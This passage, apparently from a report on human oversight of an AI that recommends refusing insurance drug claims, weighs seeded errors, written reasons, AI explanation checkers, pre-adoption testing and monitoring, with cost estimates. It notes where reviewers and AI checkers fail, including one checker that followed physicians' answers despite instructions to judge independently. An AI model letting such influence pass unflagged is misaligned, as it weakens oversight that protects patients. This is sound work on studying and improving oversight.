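Two alternatives have worked less well. According to Becker and colleagues, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect of rarity. Filming them improved detection overall but did not reduce the effect. A minimum review time might therefore do little to help a director who expects to find nothing.

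Seeding files at the rate used in the experiment would add 96 hours of review a month for an insurer with 2,400 monthly refusals (480 seeded files at 12 minutes each). One seeded file per 100 refusals would add about five hours, but nobody knows whether so few would keep directors alert. As in tests of accuracy, the seeded files should include omitted exceptions as well as wrong numbers.

### A written reason for every verdict

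Some organisations require staff to justify rejecting an AI recommendation but not accepting it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) mentions US agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

The insurer could require a short reason for both verdicts, so that approval is not the easier choice. "I agree with the AI" should not be enough. To sign the arthritis refusal, the director might have to write, "No intolerance found in the clinic notes, pages 18 to 26." A director who had opened only page 14 could not honestly write this, and someone else can check it later.

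The case for this procedure rests on reasoning. Directors may learn to paste the same sentence into every file or ask a chatbot to write one. The insurer could search for repeated wording, but varied wording would not prove that anyone had read the record. At one minute per file, writing reasons for 2,400 refusals takes 40 hours a month, more than a quarter of one director's time.

### AI tools that check the explanation first

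A separate AI system could compare the explanation with the full record before the director opens the file. It might find that the pharmacy entries add up to 14 weeks, or find raised liver values in a clinic note. It could check every file this way without fatigue.

Litvak's study of AI reviewers and errors planted in psychology papers gives some reason for optimism. The models found the first set of errors so easily that Litvak had to create subtler ones, some by deleting text. Different models tended to catch different errors, so an insurer could catch more by using several. But there were some deletions that no model caught, and an omitted exception is a similar kind of error.

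Litvak's test does not count false alarms, which determine how much work the tool creates. Suppose a checker flags 71% of wrong explanations, the share Litvak's best system caught, and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 explanations with 50 errors, it would flag about 131, but only 36 of those would be wrong. Directors who find nothing wrong in about three out of four flagged files may start to dismiss the flags.

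*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) offers a better design for testing such tools. For each scientific paper, the AI reviews one clean copy and three copies with planted errors, which range from subtle to blatant. The clean copies reveal false alarms. Each altered copy contains only about four errors, to resemble a typical real paper. An insurer could build a similar test from verified patient files.

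The checker should not see the director's provisional decision. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A checker with the same weakness might agree with the director's mistake and make it look confirmed.

Directors might also be less careful when the checker finds no problem. In an experiment described earlier, breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. Jarmak recommends that people check a sample of unflagged cases as well as flagged ones, because only the unflagged cases show what the tool misses.

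### Proof before adoption

No review procedure works reliably everywhere, so an institution cannot assume that its own will work. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green proposes that agencies should show their oversight works before they adopt a system.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first write a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision and presenting evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would run quick experiments with lay participants to find the worst problems, then test the people who will use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor users' decisions after adoption. The public or a democratically accountable body would then review the report and could reject it. Green based the proposal on Cambridge,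 Massachusetts, where city departments need council approval before using surveillance technology.

The proposal also changes who is responsible. Green argues that if an agency's leaders adopt a system without evidence that staff can oversee it, they should not be able to blame staff for failing to oversee it. For a private insurer, a state insurance regulator could take the place of the city council. The insurer would then have to defend its caseloads and software before a patient is harmed, instead of blaming the director who signed.

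One objection is that such proof is slow and expensive to obtain. Schlicker and colleagues needed about eight months to recruit 48 participants and published their results two and a half years after recruitment ended. An insurer could replace its AI system several times in that period. Delay can also harm patients if the new system would have made fewer mistakes than the current procedure.

An internal test would be much faster than a published trial, but it would still take substantial staff time. Suppose two experts verify 1,000 old files, the insurer plants errors in 100 of the explanations, and one of its directors reviews each file. At 12 minutes per person per file, the test would take 600 hours, about 10% of the time the insurer spends in a year reviewing 2,400 refusals a month. It would measure the directors' combined detection rate to within about ten percentage points.

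After a software update, the insurer could reuse the experts' findings, because they concern the record and the policy, not the AI's wording, but the directors might remember some of the files. The cost is a good reason not to repeat the full test after every small update, but a weaker reason not to run it once before the system helps to refuse anyone a drug.

### Monitoring the whole system

Some failures are almost impossible to detect from a single file. Suppose the AI starts to misread one clinic's records and wrongly recommends refusing 20 of its patients each month. If four directors share the insurer's 2,400 monthly refusals, each will see about five of these among 600. But if the clinic sends 40 requests a month and the insurer normally refuses 12%, a monthly table of refusals by clinic will show a rise from about five to more than 20.

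Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such changes, because they can follow results for whole groups of patients. Green similarly recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. A change in the figures does not prove an error, since the clinic may have started treating different patients. Monitoring would also miss a fault present from the start, unless the insurer compared similar clinics or audited files.

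Having directors judge each case before they see the AI's recommendation could make monitoring much more powerful, even if it does not improve individual decisions. Suppose directors decide 80% of cases correctly on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. With two possible verdicts, they will agree with a 90% accurate system in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Agreement falls to 56% if the system's accuracy falls to 60%, and to 20% if the system is always wrong.

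The heart-sound participants who judged first gave 240 unaided answers in each block. Software that compared those answers with the AI's could probably have detected the decline in the second block, although few participants noticed it. An insurer making this comparison would have to use the provisional decisions, because the AI has already influenced the final ones.

The insurer also needs to know when errors are found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed each item, what defects it had, how serious they were and when they were found. For refusals, the insurer could record whether an error was found at the first review, at a second review, on appeal or in an audit. If serious errors are increasingly found only on appeal, the insurer should investigate both the AI and the reviews.

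### A procedure for the arthritis refusal

An insurer could combine these methods. If the record does not explain why the patient stopped methotrexate, the director would ask the patient's doctor, and the insurer would not issue a refusal while waiting for the answer.

| Step | What happens | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Test before adoption | Directors review verified files with planted errors. The insurer adopts the system only if directors using it do at least as well as unaided directors and the AI alone. | Reasoning, prompted by the heart-sound trial |
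| Judge first | The director records how long the patient took methotrexate, why she stopped and whether an exception applies. The software then shows the AI's explanation. | Trials with conflicting results |
| Check each claim | The director compares each statement with its source and decides separately whether the explanation and the refusal are sound. | Experiments on links to evidence, with a caution about splitting up advice |
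| AI check | A separate model looks for contradictions and omitted exceptions. The director sees its objections after judging first. | Tests on scientific papers; reasoning for the order |
| Written reason | The director gives a reason with page references, whether signing or rejecting. | Reasoning |
| Second director | A colleague reviews a random 10% of signed refusals from the record alone, and every refusal that a director signed after first deciding against it. A third director settles disagreements. | Mixed evidence on double review; reasoning for the selection |
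| Seeded errors | About one file in 100 contains a planted error, and the director receives feedback on it. | Trials with students and simple displays; the rate is a guess |
| Monitoring | The insurer tracks refusals by clinic and drug, agreement with provisional decisions, and when errors come to light. | Reasoning, prompted by the heart-sound trial |

The second director reviews every case in which a colleague switched to the AI's view, because participants in the heart-sound study gave up correct answers this way. Some of these switches will be improvements, as many were in the trial by Everett and colleagues, so the director should not assume that a switch was a mistake.

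For 2,400 refusals a month, a basic 12-minute review takes 480 hours. Judging first might add up to 15%, or 72 hours, based on the slowest estimate from Everett and colleagues. Written reasons add 40 hours, second reviews of the random sample add 48, and seeded errors add 5. The total is 645 hours, which requires about 4.3 full-time directors instead of 3.2. This excludes adjudication, reviews of changed decisions and the test before adoption.

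An insurer that cannot afford every step should keep the seeded errors and the monitoring, because without them it has little way of knowing whether the other steps work.
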